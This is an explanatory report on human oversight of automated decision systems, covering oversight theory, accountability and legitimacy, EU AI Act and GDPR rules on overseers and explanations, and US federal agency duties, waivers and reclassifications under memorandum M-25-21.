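# Human oversight of AI in democratic and authoritarian states

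## What human oversight is and how political systems differ

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is supervision by a person or body that is able and prepared to notice and correct a system's errors. The problem is older than AI, and researchers have spent decades studying how people supervise autopilots, nuclear plants and weapons. Governments of every political kind now say that humans must keep control of AI, and many require someone to supervise automated systems or approve their decisions. The rules often sound alike, but supervisors differ greatly in what they can see and stop and in whom they answer to, both between democracies and authoritarian states and within each group.

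### In the loop, on the loop, absent

Software at a benefits agency might compare the income declared in a housing benefit claim with the claimant's tax records, find a mismatch and flag the claim as suspicious. If the payments continue until a caseworker opens the file and confirms a suspension, she is a human in the loop, because the system's output takes effect only after a person acts on it. If the software suspends the payments itself while the caseworker watches a list of suspensions and can lift any of them, she is a human on the loop. The agency may also have nobody watching, in which case the software stops the payments and sends the letter, and the claimant deals with a person only if he appeals.

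*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the loose metaphors of "in" and "on" the loop with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this person a gate. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. One way to apply the test is to ask what would happen to the suspension if the caseworker were at home ill. It would wait for her if she is in the loop and go through if she is on it.

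Engineers had long treated the difference between approving a computer's action and having a chance to veto it as a matter of degree. On a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer at level five acts once a human approves, and a computer at level six gives the human a short time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux hold that the person's role changes in kind between those two levels. Design researchers have begun to take up the distinction, for instance in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026).

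A person's role in oversight depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The same caseworker may have to approve suspensions but have no part in the flagging, which the software does alone. What a person can change also depends on when they are involved. Someone who watches decisions as they happen can intervene for the individual claimant. An auditor who reads the logs once a month can only improve matters for later claimants, and an official who sets the threshold for suspicion in advance affects every case without reviewing individual ones.

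Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if the organisation has systematically prepared them to monitor the system consciously and they are in a position to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A caseworker who must click "approve" on every suspension, but does so without forming a judgement, is therefore not an overseer, even though the process requires their approval. For this reason, Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. This is relevant to how EU law words its requirements.

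Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) puts less weight on the overseer's position. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation must explicitly assign, and judges it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Under this definition, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is exercising oversight. The two accounts are compatible, since Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles. But they worry that someone who keeps the process moving all day loses the distance she needs to criticise it, so they recommend a second overseer who is further from the daily work and looks at patterns across many cases.

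In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for personal data in the EU's own institutions, gives four conditions for human oversight, taken from Sterz and colleagues. The system must offer a way to intervene. The operator, such as the caseworker, must have the information to evaluate the system's decisions, real authority to override them, and intentions that fit the role. To override here means to decide to disregard, change or reverse the system's output.

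### Approval without examination

Rubber-stamping means approving a system's outputs without real examination. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence suggests that it is wrong. Both novice and experienced radiologists show this bias. Another cause is workload. A caseworker who thoroughly distrusts the software may still rubber-stamp its flags because she has two hundred to clear by Friday. Training may help with automation bias, but it does not reduce the number of cases she has to review.

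*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping as the workload grows. When people instead monitor the process from outside, their attention fades if little goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe both problems among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. Constant requests for permission produce "approval fatigue", and long reliance on automation erodes the skills a reviewer needs to catch mistakes. Much of this position paper's direct evidence on agents comes from software developers. How far its findings apply to a benefits office or a police station is still an open question, although the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described similar problems in industrial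 control rooms in 1983.

Management is sometimes an obstacle to human oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the category throughout, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS also says that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

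An organisation may have its own reasons to give a person only a nominal role in overseeing a system. *Humanwashing* (2026) points to regulation that exempted decision systems in which a human played a role. The exemption gave organisations an incentive to say that a system had a human in the loop without giving that person a real part in its decisions.

When an automated system fails, a human operator who oversaw it on paper but had little control over it can take the blame, which protects the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Its main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early newspaper reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator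 of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that they received too large a share of the blame. The idea of a moral crumple zone is harder to apply to another of her cases, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. They also found that Uber's design did too little to keep drivers attentive while they monitored a car that usually drove without their help. Blame falling on an operator is therefore not enough to establish a moral crumple zone, because one also needs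 to know what that person could see and do.

### Accountability and legitimacy

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Being blamed is therefore not the same as being accountable. An agency that publishes its error rate is transparent, but it is accountable for that rate only if a particular body can question it and it may face consequences. A minister who orders the agency to suspend fewer payments is controlling it, whereas accountability begins when the agency has to explain what it did.

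A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. When one compares political systems, the important thing about a forum is whether the actor's own hierarchy controls it. Upward accountability means answering to superiors in a state or party hierarchy. Outside accountability means answering to bodies that the hierarchy does not control, such as independent courts, legislatures, the press and voters. (Bovens has a category of "vertical" accountability, but it is wider than the upward kind: it takes in any forum with formal power over the actor, courts included.)

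By his definition, an official in a party-state, where one party directs the government, the courts and the security forces, can be fully accountable. Her superiors question her, judge her work and may dismiss her, and the chain of command ends with the party's leadership. In a parliamentary democracy, the chain runs through a minister to parliament and ends with the voters, and courts and auditors can also intervene. Upward accountability does not reliably improve oversight in either system. For example, the Polish managers who discouraged overrides were responding to it.

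Software makes it harder to identify the right actor. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. An automated suspension adds several more: the provider, which makes the system; the deployer, here the agency that uses it; whoever set the threshold; and the caseworker whose name is on the letter. A forum that holds only the caseworker to account may be blaming a "crumple zone", a person who had little control over the system's decision.

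Accountability in turn contributes to legitimacy, the accepted or justified right to decide. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in 1999. Input legitimacy comes from consent, through citizens' participation and a government that responds to them, and output legitimacy comes from results. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure between input and output. A government might therefore defend a fraud-detection system as legitimate because an elected parliament authorised it, because it catches fraud and leaves honest claimants alone, or because claimants receive reasons and a fair hearing.

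These sources of legitimacy cannot always make up for one another. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) sets out the usual view that good results can offset weak participation and popular approval can offset bad results. On this view, good procedure cannot make up for weak participation or bad results, but bad procedure can discredit both popular approval and good results. Schmidt and Wood developed the scheme for the EU, so applying it to authoritarian states goes beyond their case. Still, it shows that a government without competitive elections has to rely mainly on results to justify itself, perhaps along with orderly procedures for complaint. Where courts and newspapers cannot contradict the official account, outsiders will also find it hard to check whether the results are real. These standards concern whether an arrangement is justified, and people may still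 accept one that meets none of them or resent one that meets them all.

### How researchers classify regimes

Researchers who classify political systems look mainly at whether elections are competitive, whether courts and legislatures can restrain the executive, and whether people can speak, publish and organise freely. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg collects judgements on these questions from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to sort countries into four types.

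| Regime type | Criteria | Examples at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; courts and a legislature that constrain the executive; civil liberties and equality before the law | Germany, Netherlands, Australia |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; satisfactory suffrage and freedom of expression and association | United States, United Kingdom, Poland |
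| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | Russia, Kazakhstan, Hungary |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive; fundamental freedoms absent | China, Vietnam |

The regime types divide a continuous scale. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1, and some countries lie so close to a threshold that measurement error could put them on the other side. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies worldwide, with a range of 74 to 95. They classify the United States and Britain as electoral democracies, but place both so close to the upper threshold that either could be a liberal democracy.

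Countries also move between categories. In 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years. Its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third that year, while the electoral parts of the index held steady. This change may matter more for AI oversight than one would expect given that elections continue, because a legislature that can question the executive is one of the main outside forums. EU rules apply across different types of regime, including those of Germany and Hungary.

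A country's regime type is therefore a poor guide to any particular office or system. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China, and identifies features that help governments use them in authoritarian ways. These include the use of pooled administrative records for policing and political punishment, gaps in regulation, and users who comply so weakly with oversight procedures that the procedures are meaningless. These features appeared under both democratic and autocratic governments, in different combinations. Centralised systems under executive control, especially in security and military bodies, often escaped formal oversight. Fragmented systems spread accountability so widely that they could become entrenched. The study shows that authoritarian practices occur in democracies, but six cases are too few to establish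 how common they are there.

### Five questions about any overseer

Neither the wording of a law nor the type of regime settles how oversight works in practice, so it helps to ask the same five questions everywhere: what powers the overseer has, what information, what incentives, how the overseer is reviewed, and what the affected person can do. The first three answers could in principle be identical in a Dutch office and a Chinese one, but the last two depend more on the political system.

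1. Who can stop the system? It may be the caseworker, her manager, a ministry, the provider or nobody. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

2. What do they see? A bare risk score gives a reviewer little to disagree with. She needs to know at the moment of decision what drove the score, how confident the system is and where its limits lie. She also needs some source of evidence other than the system itself, such as the claimant's own documents.

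3. What do they risk by overriding or by approving? If a mistaken override damages a career and everyone puts a mistaken approval down to the computer, most people will approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accordingly makes it a principle that overriding should carry no career cost. The risk can also lie on the other side, where the person who signed takes the blame for an error that she had no means of detecting.

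4. Who reviews them? The reviewer may be a superior, a party body, an auditor, a court or a reporter. It matters whether this reviewer can obtain the records and impose consequences, and whether the overseer's own hierarchy can tell the reviewer to stop.

5. What can the affected person do? The claimant first has to learn that software played a part in the decision. After that he needs reasons clear enough to dispute, a human being with the power to change the result, and somewhere to take the case if the agency refuses.

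## The European Union's rules: trained overseers and individual rights

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to build risky AI systems so that people can supervise them, and requires the organisations that use those systems to appoint suitable supervisors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives individuals rights against decisions made solely by computer. People can already use these rights, and courts have interpreted them. Most of the AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply, because the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

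Those duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that can make a stand-alone system high-risk, including biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Some AI systems inside products such as medical devices and lifts also count as high-risk, because a failure could injure someone.

### What the provider must build in

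Article 14 places its main duty on the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change the article's wording.

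The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A company that sells credit-scoring software might design a screen that hides the score until the loan officer has recorded her own view. It might instead instruct the lender to have a second officer check a sample of refusals each week. The measures must match the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

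The Act then lists five things that the system must enable the overseer to do. The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it for anomalies. For a loan officer, this could mean knowing that the developers tested the score mostly on salaried employees and that it works less well for freelancers. The second is to stay aware of automation bias. The third is to interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing what probability of default a score of 640 stands for. The fourth is to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or not to use the system at all. The fifth is to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

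The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness of the tendency, and someone can know about a bias and still have it. An experiment by the Commission's own Joint Research Centre gives reason to doubt that human reviewers reliably correct a biased system. The provider also has to enable all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. Lending software could refuse applications by itself and still satisfy the article, provided that a trained person can follow what it is doing, reverse its refusals and stop it. The EU legislature has therefore mostly asked for someone on the loop, which is where Baum and Laux consider an overseer should be. The GDPR separately governs whether a bank may let software refuse people by itself.

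It is still unclear how much effort counts as "effective" oversight. European standards bodies are late with the technical standards that would give providers a checklist. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on these requirements. Some national bodies have already published their own guidance, including Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, whose handbook *Human oversight guideline* is devoted to Article 14.

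### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. One example is a camera that compares everyone entering a stadium with a list of banned fans. A passport gate does not count, because it only verifies the identity a traveller has claimed by comparing her with the photo in her passport.

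The deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Unlike the rest of Article 14, this rule puts people in the loop, because nothing may happen to the fan until both have agreed. The check is much more useful if each person examines the images alone, because a second guard who sees that his colleague has already confirmed the match is likely to agree with her.

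The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can lead to arrest or deportation, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Because the exception has to come from law, a police chief cannot waive the rule on her own. A national parliament could remove it for the whole police force, though it would still apply to a stadium.

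Other parts of the Act partly make up for this. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as the search for a kidnapping victim. Even then they normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. Article 26 will require police to request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, when they use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the data. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, which could cover the very common case of a detective who has a picture of a thief and wants a name. But the Act forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects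 based solely on the match.

### What the deployer must do

People who oversee an AI system need the authority to stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register.

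These requirements cover a good part of what the EDPS considers necessary for real oversight, but they do much less to address incentives. Article 26 sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer, and it does not protect an employee who overrides the software against her manager's wishes. The Polish employment advisers also had formal authority to override, but their managers discouraged them from using it. A regulator might read "necessary support" to include enough time and freedom from such pressure, but the article leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources.

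A company can also appear to comply without exercising oversight in practice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often cite an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. Such a chart may show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has ever changed a result.

The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The stricter training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains.

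### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of online recruitment without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

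Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token human gesture is not enough to avoid the article. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If a bank employee merely clicks "confirm", the decision still counts as solely automated.

The Court of Justice of the EU, whose rulings on EU law are final, took this further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA gave the score and a general account of its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the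 decision.

That argument would have left the applicant with nobody to ask about the score. SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, and the bank could say that an employee had decided and that the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if the person has not invoked it.

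The test depends on how recipients of a score use it. It is hard to say that the score determines the outcome if a bank's loan officers look at payslips and approve a third of the applicants with low scores, but it probably does if they approve only one in two hundred. The Court gave no percentage, and applicants cannot search the bank's files for the evidence. The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. Its reasoning also seems to apply to a team inside a bank that always follows the bank's own software, but the Court did not have to decide that.

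### What explanation the person can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this phrase means in its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer not creditworthy enough.

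The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and in a form that the person can understand, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step is not enough. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. An ordinary person can dispute a sentence such as "without the unpaid bill from March, you would have passed" more easily than source code.

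Companies often reply that the method is a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access to trade secrets in every case.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, but not critical infrastructure.

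Article 86 applies to decisions based on the system's output, even if they are not based solely on it. If a benefits caseworker carefully examines a fraud flag and then suspends a payment, the claimant may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but can still ask what part the software played. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 does not give them a second decision by a human, so for that they need another law, such as the ordinary rules on appeals against a public authority.

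The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, expects the right to have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. It may be most useful where a person took a real part in the decision, since the GDPR's right to an explanation is weakest in those cases.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

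In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may take fully automated decisions. It would also have allowed them to treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision. This would have removed one of the main arguments against automated refusals, that a bank could have asked an employee to decide instead.

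The member states appear to have rejected the change early on. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the Council's first compromise text seemed to drop it. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) covers personal data, AI training and cookies, and does not mention any change to Article 22. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its position. Until the institutions agree on a text, Article 22 and the case law on it still apply.

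Other changes could still weaken the right to an explanation in practice. The Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse people's requests for their personal data if the requests are made for purposes other than data protection. Workers often use such requests in disputes with employers, as Uber drivers have done. Turki (2026) reports in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data rights.

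### A loan application, from score to court

Suppose a nurse in Cologne applies online for a car loan. The bank's website requests a score from a credit agency, the score falls below the bank's minimum, and the software rejects her application. Since no person took part, this is an automated decision under Article 22. The bank can defend it as necessary for the contract, but then it has to offer her human intervention.

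She asks for a person to review her case and explains that the agency's file still shows a phone bill as unpaid, although she settled it two years ago. The reviewer must consider her evidence and have the power to approve the loan. If he only runs the same score again, the review is not meaningful. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive strengthens her position by giving borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever the credit check involves automated processing, even if an employee also took part. National rules under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

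She also writes to the credit agency. It normally has a month to answer and must correct inaccurate data. If the lender relies heavily on the score, the agency must also give her the kind of explanation the Court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. She might learn from it that her score would have passed without the phone bill.

If the agency refuses, she can complain free of charge to the data protection authority, which can order the agency to disclose or correct the data. If the authority rejects her complaint or gives her no update for three months, she can take the authority to court. She can also sue the bank or the agency directly and claim compensation for damage. A judge who is unsure what EU law requires can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a court of last instance generally must do so.

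This route works, but it is slow. In the SCHUFA case, the regional data protection authority rejected the applicant's complaint in June 2020, and the Court of Justice answered the German judges' questions three and a half years later. The nurse may have bought the car some other way before her case is resolved. Courts also do not usually order a bank to lend, so she can realistically hope for a corrected file, an explanation and a new decision.

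Once the AI Act's duties apply to the bank's system, the bank will have to keep the system's logs and tell her that it used a high-risk system. She will also be able to complain under the Act to a market surveillance authority, normally the financial supervisor for a bank. That authority can use her complaint to investigate the bank's oversight, but the Act does not require it to decide her case.

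Job applicants have a harder time. If software ranks four hundred applications and a recruiter reads only the top twenty, no person has looked at the other three hundred and eighty. There is a good argument that the software alone rejected them, even though the company can truthfully say that a human chose whom to hire. An applicant first has to find out that software ranked the applications, which a standard rejection email may not mention.

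### Who supervises the overseers

Several bodies check whether providers and deployers meet these duties, and a single decision can fall under the powers of more than one body.

| Body | Whom it supervises | Main powers | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Providers and deployers under the AI Act | Inspect, demand documents, order corrections or withdrawal | National courts |
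| Data protection authority | Organisations that process personal data; usually also police, migration and court systems under the AI Act | Decide complaints, order disclosure or stop processing, impose fines | National courts |
| Fundamental rights body, such as an equality body | Organisations with duties under EU rights law | Obtain AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority | Depends on national law |
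| AI Office of the European Commission | Providers of systems built on their own general-purpose models; very large platforms and search engines | Inspect, order changes, impose fines and daily penalties | Court of Justice of the EU |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | The EU's own institutions | Investigate, order changes, impose fines | Court of Justice of the EU |

The 2026 amendments enlarged the AI Office's role. According to the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the Office alone supervises a provider that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. It can enter business premises, question staff and order a company to give it access to a system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. A national authority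 that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

This authority seldom extends to deployers. If a recruitment agency uses an AI assistant from a company that also built the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the company and a national authority supervises the agency. A rejected applicant may not know whether the software or the agency's careless review was at fault, so she may not know which supervisor to approach. Bovens's problem of many hands therefore applies to the supervisors too.

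Fundamental rights bodies have a less direct role. Under the amended rules, they request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. An equality body that suspects hiring software of discriminating against women can get the records this way even if no applicant has complained, but how quickly it gets them depends on the market surveillance authority.

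Data protection authorities have the strongest guarantee of independence, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires it. The AI Office, by contrast, is part of the Commission, the EU's executive. However, it must publish its decisions on breaches and penalties, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase its fines.

Most of the other supervisors are national, so the EU's system depends on how well each state protects them from its government. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. The ruling showed that a body outside the national hierarchy could judge the government's conduct, but it came more than two years after the commissioner's removal and did not reverse it. States also decide how far their own public authorities can be fined under the GDPR and the AI Act, so an agency like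 the one responsible for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal might face orders and lawsuits but no fine.

### Delay, exemptions and AI agents

The oversight duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The reason is understandable, since companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance without knowing what assessors would accept. For affected people, though, the delay means more than a year in which the AI Act does not require a lender or employer to have a trained overseer.

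Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an older scoring tool indefinitely without meeting Articles 14 and 26, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Public authorities and their providers, however, must bring older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030.

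It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. As White & Case point out, the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. A deployer could therefore argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027, and the courts may have to decide.

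The Act also exempts AI systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 changes kept this exemption. The Act applies if police use the same software for ordinary criminal investigations, but an intelligence service that uses it only to protect national security needs neither an overseer under Article 26 nor a second person to confirm a match. National law may require its own safeguards, but these will differ between member states.

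The five abilities in Article 14 are also harder to exercise over AI agents. They suit a system that produces a score, a match or a recommendation that someone can examine before anything irreversible happens. An agent that handles job applications might search for information about a candidate, write to a former employer, schedule an interview and then cancel it. By the time the recruiter looks, there may be no single output left to reverse, and pressing "stop" would not recall the message. Asking her to approve every step would bring back the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

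Article 14 of the AI Act says that oversight must be commensurate with a system's autonomy, so a provider of a more independent agent has to offer stronger controls. These could include limits on what the agent may do without permission, or a delay before it sends messages. The article also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, so a provider that cannot make this possible should not be able to sell the agent for use in hiring. It is impossible to tell before December 2027 whether the authorities will enforce the article that strictly.

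## The United States and Britain: agency duties, waivers and pending laws

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act or the GDPR. The main rules for federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that is known as M-25-21. California has written its own rules for companies. Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rule on automated decisions. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has yet decided who should oversee the most capable AI models. Members of Congress have proposed three bills on this, and the British government wants an international agreement called the Manchester Compact.

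| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | In force since April 2025 | OMB |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Larger companies that handle Californians' data | Final, with duties starting on 1 January 2027 | The state's privacy agency or legislature; Congress could displace them |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Public bodies and companies in the UK | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 | Parliament; ministers can adjust some definitions |
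| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Developers of the most capable models | Proposed | Congress |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that sign up | Proposed | Those governments |

### What federal agencies must do

The strictest requirements in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud, assessing asylum seekers and hiring federal staff. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a system does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer's job is to promote AI as well as to manage its risks.

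An agency must test a high-impact system and assess its likely effects before deploying it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and give users and the public a way to comment. It must also ensure human oversight and intervention "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.

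The AI Act is much more specific than M-25-21 about what an overseer must be able to do, but M-25-21 offers more to affected people, at least on paper. Agencies must give them a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", whereas Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them only to an explanation. However, the memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency simply for failing to set up the appeal.

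These minimum practices do not bind the intelligence agencies. The memorandum also leaves out national security systems, for which agencies follow other policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. For everything else, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

### Waivers and reclassification

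Within an agency, only the chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

Agencies have hardly used this waiver power. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that the Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. The department had excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. It also classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool may not have needed a waiver.

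Reclassifying a system is an easier way to avoid the requirements. The Department of Energy took two systems at another laboratory out of the high-impact category in April 2026, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Some of these changes are probably right, since one of the Energy systems was Microsoft's office assistant, which is seldom a principal basis for decisions. The Department of Veterans Affairs, meanwhile, filled in the compliance information for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses.

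In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration enforcement agency ICE, listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It listed another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. One of these 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records. DHS reasoned that ELITE only produces addresses, which are not a principal basis for any decision. Although an address does not determine whether someone is deportable, it may determine whose home officers visit.

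ICE classed its face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact. Agents photograph a person, and the app compares the face with government records. Agents had been using it since May 2025, but by January 2026 ICE had not finished the impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process.

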